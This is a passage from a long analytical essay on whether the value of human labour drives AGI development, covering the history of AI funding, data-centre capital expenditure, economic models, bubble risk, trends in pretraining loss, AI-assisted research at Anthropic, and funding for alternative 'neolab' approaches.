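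The list is good evidence that societies sometimes turn down large benefits, but weaker evidence that companies turn down large profits, even though AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to capture substantial value. A cooler planet would benefit almost everyone, but nobody could charge them for it. Most of the gain from an earlier Covid-19 vaccine would likewise have gone to the public. In both cases, companies could have captured only a tiny share of the benefit, so no rich company had a strong reason to fight the opposition.

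Few of these technologies had an estimated value close to the wage bill. The highest estimate for geoengineering is about a sixth of it, and the highest for nuclear power is less than a six-thousandth. Even if AGI developers earned only $600 billion a year, the low estimate from earlier, that would be 60 times the most that AI Impacts thinks nuclear power was worth to the countries that rejected it. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that AI pays off sooner. A company can train and release a system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, while a nuclear power station takes many years to build. Governments should therefore find AI harder to restrict.

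This is a strong argument against expecting ethics or protest to stop AGI everywhere for good, but a weaker one against expecting them to delay it. California took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways only six days after the construction-zone incident, despite the company's safety record and the trillions of dollars that people expect from self-driving vehicles. A larger market can also provoke more resistance. Nuclear power threatened the pay of few people besides coal miners, but the wage bill is the income of 3.6 billion people, most of whom can vote.

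## Has investment in AI followed the prize or the progress?

In the summer of 1956, researchers met at Dartmouth College to start a field they called artificial intelligence. They had asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 and received $7,500. American workers alone already earned trillions of dollars a year in today's money, and some of the researchers expected machines to take over that work. Herbert Simon, who attended, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any job a person can do.

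Investors have spent most of their money on AI very recently, although the prize was already large before then. The size of the prize therefore doesn't seem to explain the timing. Between 2022 and 2026, yearly spending by the five American companies that build most AI data centres rose about fivefold, while the world's wage bill rose by roughly a quarter.

### Seventy years of funding

The first large funders were American government agencies, and they usually paid after seeing something work. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The agencies then spent about $20 million on machine translation. In 1966 a committee of experts reported that human translators were faster, cheaper and more accurate. Most of the funding then stopped, even though the Cold War continued and the government wanted Russian translated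 as much as ever.

Funding for AI as a whole also fell in the 1970s. The defence research agency DARPA had given a few universities millions of dollars a year with few conditions. Researchers there wrote programs that could solve algebra problems and stack toy blocks, but the number of possibilities to search grew explosively as the problems got larger. The mathematician James Lighthill emphasised this difficulty in a damning report for the British government in 1973, and Britain stopped funding AI research at all but a few universities. In 1974 DARPA cancelled a speech recognition programme worth $3 million a year. Disappointing results were one reason for the American cuts. Another was that Congress had told the military to pay only for research with a direct military use.

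Investment in AI recovered in the 1980s, once expert systems had begun to save companies money. These programs apply rules collected from human specialists. One checked customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it an estimated $40 million a year. By 1985 companies were spending about $1 billion a year on AI.

In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason and hold a conversation. DARPA responded with its own programme, which cost about $1 billion over a decade and included work on a self-driving military vehicle. These are the clearest early cases of heavy investment before anyone knew whether the goal was feasible, and both programmes missed their most ambitious targets. Expert systems also proved expensive to maintain, and they made absurd mistakes when a case fell outside their rules. The market for the specialised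 computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and DARPA cut its AI funding heavily.

For the next two decades, academic grants paid for most research on neural networks, the method behind today's AI. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a yearly image recognition contest. Each program could make five guesses per picture. The Toronto network got all five wrong for 15.3 percent of pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The researchers had trained it in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Within months, Google bought their company for a reported $44 million, and in January 2014 it bought the London company DeepMind for a reported $500 million or more.

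IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, a far more famous result than the Toronto one, but no investment boom followed. A chess machine was hard to adapt to other uses, whereas companies could use the Toronto method for speech, translation and advertising. Investors needed both a sign that the technology worked and a market where it could earn money.

A few funders did pay before the evidence came in. OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges in December 2015, though donors gave only a small part of that. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in July 2019. By then OpenAI's GPT-2 could write a passable page of text, but nobody had measured how much better a larger model would be.

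Jared Kaplan and colleagues published such measurements in January 2020. They trained many language models of different sizes and recorded the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If C is the computing power used in training, they found that:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11 percent. The pattern held over such a wide range that a company could estimate the loss from a larger training run before paying for it. OpenAI released the much larger GPT-3 a few months later.

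ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million users within two months. Even then, most of the investment did not come for another year. Capital expenditure by the five data centre builders fell slightly in 2023, then rose by 51 percent in 2024 (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*).

Apart from the government programmes of the 1980s and some early bets on OpenAI, the large investments came after the results. The value of human labour still matters, because good news justifies more investment when the prize is larger. Suppose investors once thought AGI was 30 years away, with a 1 percent chance of success, and now think it is ten years away, with a 10 percent chance. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the earlier date makes the prize worth 6.7 times as much today, and the better odds multiply that by ten, for a 67-fold increase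 in total. If the prize were small, the same increase would not pay for one data centre.

### What the companies are spending

The table gives the five companies' capital expenditure in billions of dollars. The October forecasts come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which covers four of the companies. The other figures come from Wachter and Wachter's June paper.

| Company | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 (June paper) | 2026 (October forecast) | 2027 (June paper) |
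|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 31 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | not covered | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 381 | 755 | 720–740 without Oracle | 1,090 |

The four companies in the October column now expect to spend $30 billion to $50 billion more in 2026 than the June paper assumed. If Oracle spends its $65 billion, the five companies will spend around $795 billion in total. That is about 2.5 percent of American GDP, or the cost of the whole Apollo programme every four months. In the third quarter, the four other than Oracle spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to late deliveries by its suppliers.

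These totals are a rough measure of investment in AI, and an even rougher measure of investment in AGI. They include Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but leave out smaller builders, such as xAI and CoreWeave, which spent about $38 billion in 2025. The companies also measure capital expenditure in slightly different ways, and they spend some of it outside the United States.

The 2027 column is less certain than the others, because no company had given formal guidance for that year. Wachter and Wachter estimated it from contracts, leases and public statements. For example, the $285 billion figure for Amazon is based partly on promises to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of computing and Anthropic with five.

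### A productivity jump inferred from investment

A company that spends this much must expect a large return. Wachter and Wachter calculate that AI would have to become about 2.7 times as productive as before to justify the spending.

In their model, the output of the AI sector depends on its productivity, z, and its stock of capital, K:

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

The number α is capital's share of income. Companies keep buying chips and data centres until the last dollar earns just enough to cover wear and the return that investors require. Solving for that point gives:

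desired capital = z × constant

The constant depends on the required return, the rate at which equipment loses value, the chance of further jumps in productivity, and α. If these stay the same, a 2.7-fold rise in productivity makes companies want 2.7 times as much capital.

This can justify a sevenfold rise in yearly spending, from $155 billion to $1,090 billion, because much of the spending is a one-off expansion. Suppose equipment loses a quarter of its value every year. Spending $155 billion a year then maintains a stock worth $620 billion. If companies want 2.7 times as much, they need about $1,670 billion of equipment, so they have to buy an extra $1,050 billion on top of their normal replacements. After that, about $420 billion a year is enough to maintain the larger stock.

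The calculation assumes that companies are rational and maximise their value. If they are overspending, the 2.7 reflects their optimism rather than the productivity of AI. The calculation also can't show whether money follows progress, because the model assumes that companies are responding to an unexpected jump in productivity.

Wachter and Wachter calculate that a single 2.7-fold jump in the AI sector would add about five percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030, an outcome far short of AGI. On this calculation, the big technology companies' spending on AI would make sense even if they expected it to be only a very good business. The spending is therefore not proof that they expect AGI within a few years, as people sometimes claim.

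Larger gains depend on further jumps. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another jump in each of two years, which they choose to represent maximum uncertainty. This implies a 25 percent chance of no further jump, a 50 percent chance of one and a 25 percent chance of two. With two more, AI would be about 20 times as productive as before the first. Across their scenarios, the added growth by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points. For later years, they use stock market prices to estimate a chance of about 4 percent a year of another such jump, which is not the chance of AGI.

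### Why not $25 trillion?

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), produced a far larger number. Under its standard settings, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a fifth of world output and 66 times what the five companies spent that year.

The model has three linked parts. First, investment buys chips and funds research into better chips and software. This increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. Second, effective compute automates work. Using more of it for training lets AI do a larger share of all tasks, and using more of it to run trained systems provides more digital workers for each task. Third, automation raises output, some of which pays for more chips and research. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to maximise the present value of everyone's consumption.

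A simple calculation makes $25 trillion look less strange. Suppose full automation would double world output, which was $118 trillion in 2025. Each month of automation would add nearly $10 trillion in output. If automation were ten years away, getting it a month earlier would be worth about $6 trillion today at a discount rate of 5 percent. Spending $25 trillion would pay off if it brought automation forward by a little over four months.

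Epoch AI also published comments from a reviewer, who called the model an impressive achievement and recommended publication. One of the reviewer's objections was that the model fixes how well people and AI complement each other, when this will probably change as AI improves. A system that now does routine work for an experienced professional might later supervise or replace that professional. The reviewer also wanted more discussion of the new tasks that could appear as AI takes over old ones, and asked how the results would change if the rapid improvement in software efficiency eventually levelled off.

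The objection most relevant to the $25 trillion concerns the planner. Real companies ignore much of the benefit of their research to others, which makes them invest too little. But they also ignore some of the harm, such as political instability or people losing control of weapons, and they may invest too much in the hope of winning a monopoly. So the reviewer didn't think it was obvious that companies do too little AI research.

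Actual spending is lower than the model's partly because the planner counts the whole benefit to society, while a company counts only the share it can capture. The planner in the standard version also knows in advance how much computing power automation requires. Investors don't, and the paper says that uncertainty should lead to more moderate investment. The model has optional settings for both problems. Nobody could have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025 anyway, because chip makers and power companies could have supplied only a tiny fraction of what that money would buy.

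Another explanation is that the model may be wrong about what computing power can do. It assumes that enough effective compute will automate every task, and it leaves out the supply of data. If AGI needs a scientific idea that nobody has had, spending trillions on chips might bring it no closer. The $25 trillion is how much it would be worth spending if spending reliably produced AGI, so the figure can't be used as evidence that it does.

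### Is it a bubble?

Others think the companies are already spending far too much. They reject the assumption that the companies invest rationally, and argue that each spends because its rivals do and because the size of the market has dazzled investors. If they are right, investment has followed the prize after all, or at least investors' beliefs about it.

If equipment worth $1,670 billion loses a quarter of its value each year and investors want a 15 percent return, the companies have to earn about $670 billion a year from it after running costs. This is only about 1 percent of the world's wage bill, but it is more than three times the annual sales that Anthropic reportedly hopes to reach by the end of the decade. The companies can also earn some of it from advertising and ordinary cloud services.

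Investors can lose money even if they are right about the technology. In the late 1990s American telecommunications companies correctly expected internet traffic to grow enormously, but they laid far more cable than customers needed at the time. Prices collapsed, and several of the largest companies went bankrupt. Investment in that boom peaked at about 1.5 percent of American GDP, according to Wachter and Wachter, well below the current figure for AI. British railway shareholders lost money in a similar way in the 1840s. The cables and tracks remained, and other people made good use of them.

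The financial results of October 2026 looked better than one would expect in a pure bubble. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong demand for AI at Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, along with "monstrous" spending. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reported that Microsoft generated much more cash than analysts expected, but that rising costs were forcing some of its rivals to raise more money from outside investors. A company that pays for data centres out of profits can survive a mistake more easily than one that borrows.

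Strong demand is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it comes from AI companies that are spending investors' money. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, so the cloud companies have helped finance some of their own largest customers. If OpenAI or Anthropic could no longer raise money, the cloud companies would lose sales and their stakes would fall in value at the same time.

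A crash could delay AGI by cutting research budgets, as the collapse of 1987 did. The data centres would remain, though chips go out of date much faster than railway tracks. A crash would be weak evidence about whether AGI is feasible, just as the bankruptcies of telecommunications companies were weak evidence about the future of the internet.

### What did the money buy?

Investment in AI has certainly bought more computing power. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. A separate Epoch AI overview estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that each dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computing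 as the year before. Most of the growth therefore came from higher spending, and the rest from better and cheaper chips.

It is harder to say how much progress this computing power produced. In November 2026 OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which records one kind of progress. It describes how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous collection of text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to use this measure to agree on safety limits.

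The measure is log-perplexity, another name for loss. A model predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next, and log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), so lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the token that came next.

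OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, and the evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to the scores. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and just under one year at the new rate.

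Spending did not jump sevenfold in February 2026, so money alone can't explain the timing. The five companies' capital expenditure more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, but Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The products improved a great deal in that time, mainly because OpenAI taught its models to reason at length before answering. It did this in later stages of training, which log-perplexity doesn't measure, so the record understates progress before 2026 and probably exaggerates how sharply progress sped up afterwards.

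gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an undramatic explanation for the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power that it already had.

The 2020 formula supports this account. If OpenAI had increased its training compute fivefold every year after releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, the formula predicts that log-perplexity would have fallen from 0.91 to about 0.71 by March 2026. The model that scored 0.76 came later and still had not reached 0.71, so OpenAI may have just been catching up. This is only a rough check, because Kaplan and colleagues derived the formula from web text and OpenAI measured loss on code.

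Measurement error could also explain part of the jump. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which can affect the scores. Anthropic has since published its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows that its models' loss has also fallen over time. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits.

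Better data has also helped. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they made it about 44 times as efficient in six years, whereas computing that grew fivefold a year would increase more than 15,000-fold. The experiments were tiny by industry standards and left out companies' secret methods, so they probably miss some of the leading companies' efficiency gains.

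### Money or AI assistance?

AI systems now help with AI research, which could speed up progress without any increase in spending. METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance.

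The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analysed the tests, and the estimate was 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

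Two critics think METR gave AI too much of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with more productive researchers will also buy more computing power for their experiments, which is separate from the computing used to train the final models. He uses a formula in which:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

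If research compute had stayed on its old path, AI would have needed to multiply research labour by about 3.5 to double the speed of progress. If labour and compute had grown in the same proportion, each would only have needed to double. Labour would then account for 55 percent of the speed-up, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. The rest would come from money, though Anthropic might have had less reason to spend it without AI assistance.

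The second critic, nostalgebraist, argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason. Nobody credited AI agents for that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress made a similar jump in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted the same kind of training on a large scale a year after OpenAI. METR thinks that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and its 80 percent applies to the more recent speed-up.

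Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a middle position. If progress doubled while training compute grew no faster than before, extra research labour must be useful even without a matching increase in computing power. But a shortage of computing power could still limit progress once it is several times as fast as today. Money would then matter more again, because AI researchers would have too few chips to test all their ideas.

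Money and AI assistance can't be fully separated, since AI systems that do research run on chips, which cost money. In the simple patent-race model, AI assistance raises *a*, the ease of the problem, so each dollar speeds up a breakthrough more than it did before, which gives investors a reason to spend more. Progress can therefore attract money that produces further progress, and this is a better reason to expect AGI soon than the size of the wage bill.

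### A developer that chose to wait

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making sure AI systems do what their developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

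This is a real but small exception to the idea that nobody will hold back when the prize is so large. If the delay postponed a $6 trillion prize by six weeks, it would cost the winner about $65 billion at a discount rate of 10 percent. The actual effect is probably much less, since Anthropic's smaller research projects continue and its rivals can keep training. In its response to the announcement, the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

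## Would the money find another route if the current one failed?

Nearly all the leading AI companies are following the same research direction, large language models. If language models stop short of AGI, the argument from the value of labour depends on its fourth premise, that the same money will lead researchers to another direction.

When expert systems disappointed investors in 1987, they left AI for years instead of funding another approach, although researchers had published a practical way to train neural networks with several layers in 1986. Funding neural networks would not have helped the investors much, because the computers of 1987 were far too slow to show what the networks could do. Some people expect a quicker recovery next time because fast computers now exist.

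### How long until the next big idea?

Scott Alexander made this case in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He was answering people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a "new paradigm", a research direction very different from language models. He argued that even if language models aren't enough, their successor could arrive soon.

He starts from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which dates from 2017. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted nine years will probably last about nine more. The reasoning is that we don't know how far we are through the wait between the transformer and an equally important successor, so today could equally well fall at any point in that wait. The successor comes within t years only if the nine years so far make up at least 9/(t + 9) of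 the whole wait. The chance of this is:

1 − 9/(t + 9) = t/(t + 9)

The chance is 3/12, or 25 percent, within three years and 50 percent within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the nine in the formula becomes 16, so the chance is 25 percent within about five years and 50 percent within 16.

The rule uses only the elapsed time. It would give the same answer if the world's workers earned far less than $60 trillion a year, so it can't show that a large prize brings a new research direction sooner. Money is relevant only to Alexander's other remarks. He expects the successor to come sooner than the rule predicts because AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented pace and, he says, AI systems will soon add to their number.

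The result also depends on which advances count. Alexander's list of landmarks includes an early kind of layered network in 1967, and the next entry is deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied the rule in 1976 would have given the next landmark a 50 percent chance of arriving by 1985, but it arrived 25 years after that. The rule gave a 21 percent chance of a wait at least that long, so the delay doesn't refute it, but it shows how little the rule narrows down the date. The list also includes the reasoning models of 2024. If the wait were measured from then, the median would be only two years.

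The formula is the same as Davidson's with N set to 1, though he preferred 300. His caution suits a goal that nobody has reached. Researchers have found important new methods in AI several times, so a much smaller N is reasonable here. But a new method isn't AGI, and AGI might need more than one. If such advances arrive at a constant hazard rate of 7.7 percent a year, which also gives a 50 percent chance within nine years, the chance of at least one within ten years is about 54 percent, but the chance of at least two is only 18 percent.

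### Computing power that the next method could use

Alexander's best argument about money is that the data centres needed to scale up a new method already exist. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and he thinks companies needed most of that time to build larger and larger systems. They wouldn't have to repeat this if somebody found a new method in 2030. Any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly train a very large system.

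The Toronto researchers' use of video-game graphics cards in 2012 is a good precedent. The AI researcher Sara Hooker calls this sort of luck a "hardware lottery", because an idea's success depends partly on whether suitable hardware happens to exist. Chip makers now design their products around the calculations used in language models, so a new method that relies on similar calculations could use today's data centres immediately, but a very different one might run badly on them.

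Alexander also expects companies to change direction quickly if they have to. He thinks if larger language models stopped improving results, there would be a few months of confusion while companies tried proposals they already had. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski gives some evidence for this. OpenAI changed its approach in 2022, when it trained a model on human feedback to hold conversations, and again in 2024, when it trained models to reason at length on problems with checkable answers. Demski concluded that the companies were not locked into one method.

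Both changes kept the language model and added a new stage of training, so they show that companies can improve the current approach, which is easier than switching to another. Benson-Tilsen objects that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search, and that people have found few of them so far. Demski replies that AI researchers can fail and try again, and that AI systems need only become good enough at research to help find the rest.

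### Simultaneous discovery

If several people usually make the same discovery independently, it hardly matters which of them gets funding. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that such multiple discoveries are the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 of them and found that 179 had two independent discoverers and 51 had three. The telephone and the modern way of smelting aluminium, which the founders of Mechanize use as examples, fit this pattern.

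But the same data suggest that scientists also miss a great deal. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared researchers to blindfolded people picking apples. If 1,000 people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, about 368 apples are reached for by one person, 184 by two, 61 by three and 368 by nobody. This predicts one triple discovery for every three doubles, close to Merton's ratio of 51 to 179. So simultaneous discovery can be common even when researchers overlook more than a third of the ideas within their reach.

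More researchers would miss fewer ideas. With 2,000 people, the share of untouched apples falls to 14 percent, and with 5,000 it falls below 1 percent. A large prize could therefore make AGI less dependent on any one research direction, but only if the newcomers spread out. If 4,900 of the 5,000 people went to one branch after somebody found fruit there, the rest of the tree would get less attention than it did from the original 1,000.

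Companies can also choose the same project by accident, because they don't know what their rivals are working on. In a growth model by the economist Gabrovski, several firms pursue the same idea while nobody develops some others.

In about a third of Merton's cases, by his count, the discoveries were at least ten years apart. So an idea can be within reach for a decade before a second person finds it, and presumably before the first person does too.

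### What are AI companies exploring?

In an online discussion in October 2025 about whether AI was a bubble, one participant argued that the incentives and resources to find the right architecture were already in place, at least if something like current technology could produce AGI. Another replied that perhaps 99 percent of the money went into turning language models into products, and that well-known researchers still complained that nobody wanted to fund basic research. The 99 percent figure was an impression, and the second participant admitted not knowing whether basic research had become easier or harder to fund.

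Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went into the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. Final training was also a minority of this spending at two smaller Chinese companies, at 23 percent for MiniMax and 12 percent for Z.ai.

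AI companies therefore explore much more than their products suggest. But "exploration" here includes experiments with slightly different language models, and the data don't separate these from work on something entirely new. OpenAI reportedly accounted for "training" and "research" computing separately. Epoch AI estimated the research part at about $2 billion in 2024, assuming that OpenAI was spreading the cost over two years, but nobody outside the company knows exactly what it included.

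Even a tiny share of these budgets is a lot of money. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If it used 1 percent of that for methods unrelated to language models, it would spend $500 million, half of what Microsoft invested in the company in 2019. Even if the participant who said 99 percent is right about the proportions, there could still be more money for unusual ideas than ever before.

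*A narrowing of AI research?* looks at published papers instead of budgets. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) took 1.84 million papers from a large online archive, used software to pick out those about AI, and sorted them into several hundred topics by the words in their abstracts. They measured diversity in several ways, such as how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how different the topics were from one another. They found that diversity had stagnated in recent years, even though 60 percent of the AI papers had appeared after 2018.

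Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers and were more influential. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing. Klinger and colleagues worry that this could lock the field into one design too early, as happened with petrol cars and a type of nuclear reactor that suited the military.

Work on every topic can grow even while diversity stagnates. If the number of papers doubles and the mix of topics stays the same, the number on each minority topic doubles too. The data also end in August 2020, before ChatGPT drew far more people and money to language models. The narrowing is probably worse now, but the data are too old to confirm it.

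### Money for other methods

Investors have recently begun to back alternatives, even though language models are still improving. Famous researchers have founded so many start-ups to pursue their own ideas about AI that these companies now have a name, neolabs. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that owns stakes in several of them, estimates that neolabs pursuing general intelligence have raised $15 billion, compared with nearly $400 billion for the leading AI companies.

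Ineffable Intelligence, a London company run by the former Google DeepMind researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest ever seed round (Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). Silver is betting on reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Most companies apply it to a model that has already learned from human text, but Ineffable plans to skip that step and let its systems learn in simulations, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

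Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta to build world models, which learn to predict what happens next in an environment rather than in a text. His company, AMI, raised $1.03 billion when it was less than three months old (Bloomberg, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). Another world-model company, Odyssey, raised $310 million in June 2026 (Dotson, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*, 2026). Sara Hooker raised $50 million for Adaption Labs, which aims to build AI that uses less computing power (Kahn, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, 2026).

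The table adds three better-funded neolabs. Their totals, and all the dates, come from FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*. The dates are its median forecasts of when each company will first have one of the world's leading models.

| Company | Approach | Money raised | Forecast date of a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | About $8 billion | April 2031 |
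| Reflection AI | Open models that anyone can download | About $4.6 billion | October 2031 |
| Thinking Machines | Models for business customers | More than $2 billion | January 2032 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning from the start | $1.1 billion | October 2036 |
| AMI | World models | $1.03 billion | June 2039 |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million in its latest round | Not covered |
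| Adaption Labs | AI that uses less computing | $50 million | Not covered |

The companies whose work differs most from language models have raised the least. Reflection AI and Thinking Machines compete on the same rankings as the large companies, so much of the $15 billion probably funds variations on the current approach. The forecasts for Ineffable and AMI are very uncertain and may be unfair to them. FutureSearch points out that a ranking of text models would barely reflect success with world models.

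These sums are large by the standards of AI's history but small by those of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion between OpenAI's founding and the release of ChatGPT, according to Radical Ventures. Capital expenditure on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year (Epoch AI). At that rate, companies would spend the equivalent of AMI's first round in about nine hours.

How much this matters depends on ε, which measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to spending in the simple patent-race model. When ε is low, extra money adds little, so poorer competitors are not as far behind. The neolabs have raised about 4 percent as much as the leading companies. If their directions were equally promising and they also spent about 4 percent as much, their hazard rate would be about 19 percent of the leading companies' at ε = 0.5, and 44 percent at ε = 0.25.

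FutureSearch's forecaster finds the investors' reasoning odd, because backing a neolab would make sense only if language models levelled off. If they soon automate AI research instead, OpenAI or Anthropic will probably reach superintelligence before any neolab has a competitive system. But even investors who don't expect language models to level off could make money if a larger company buys the start-up, and a small chance of an enormous success can justify a $1 billion bet. The funding shows that some investors will pay for another route before the current one fails.

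Companies might not put more money into alternatives if progress in language models stalled. Nvidia and Google have invested in neolabs, but they also earn a great deal from the boom in language models. If that boom ended in a crash, they would have less money for alternatives when those mattered most. If language models levelled off without a crash and remained a very good business, companies would have plenty of money but less reason to risk it on something new.

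### Why competitors make the same bet

Competition can push too many researchers towards the same problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, explain this with two researchers and two problems. Suppose solving one problem is worth $15 million and solving the other $10 million. A researcher working alone has a 50 percent chance of solving either, and two working on the same problem have a 75 percent chance. If they split up, the expected value of their work is $12.5 million. If both choose the more valuable problem, it is only $11.25 million. But each can then expect half of that, about $5.6 million, compared with $5 million for switching to the other problem, so both stay on the more valuable one.

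Part of what the second researcher expects to win would otherwise have gone to the first. Patents don't fix this, because they reward people for solving a problem but don't give anyone the exclusive right to work on it.

Hopenhayn and Squintani model a choice between different problems rather than between approaches to the same goal, but something similar can happen with AGI. Suppose approach A has a 60 percent chance of being workable and approach B a 50 percent chance, and that a team on a workable approach succeeds half the time. If two teams both choose A, the chance that at least one builds AGI is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 percent. If one team chooses each approach, it is 47.5 percent. But each team has a 22.5 percent chance of winning the prize if both choose A, and a team that switched to B would have only about 21 percent (counting a tie as half a win), so neither team tries B.

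The size of the prize doesn't affect this choice. AGI is worth the same whichever approach produces it, so doubling the prize doubles the expected reward for both. A bigger prize helps only by attracting more teams. If a third team joins, its chance of winning is 17.5 percent on A and almost 19 percent on B, because A has become crowded. So it chooses B, and the overall chance of success rises to 59 percent. This is the best theoretical support for the fourth premise, and it fits the recent appearance of neolabs.

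The example leaves out what companies earn before they reach AGI. They can still sell a language model that falls short of AGI to write software and answer customers' questions, while an unfinished alternative may earn them nothing. In an abstract on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus conclude that competing firms race towards easy projects, and that both patents and prizes can steer research in the wrong direction. To steer research well, a government would have to know about inventions that nobody has made yet.

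The success of language models makes this problem worse. Customers won't pay for a new method until it can do something language models can't, and language models can do more every month.

Researchers are also hard to redirect. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, offered grants for work on particular topics. Scientists were far more likely to apply if the topic resembled their previous work, and the size of the grant mattered much less. Being in the top 1 percent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

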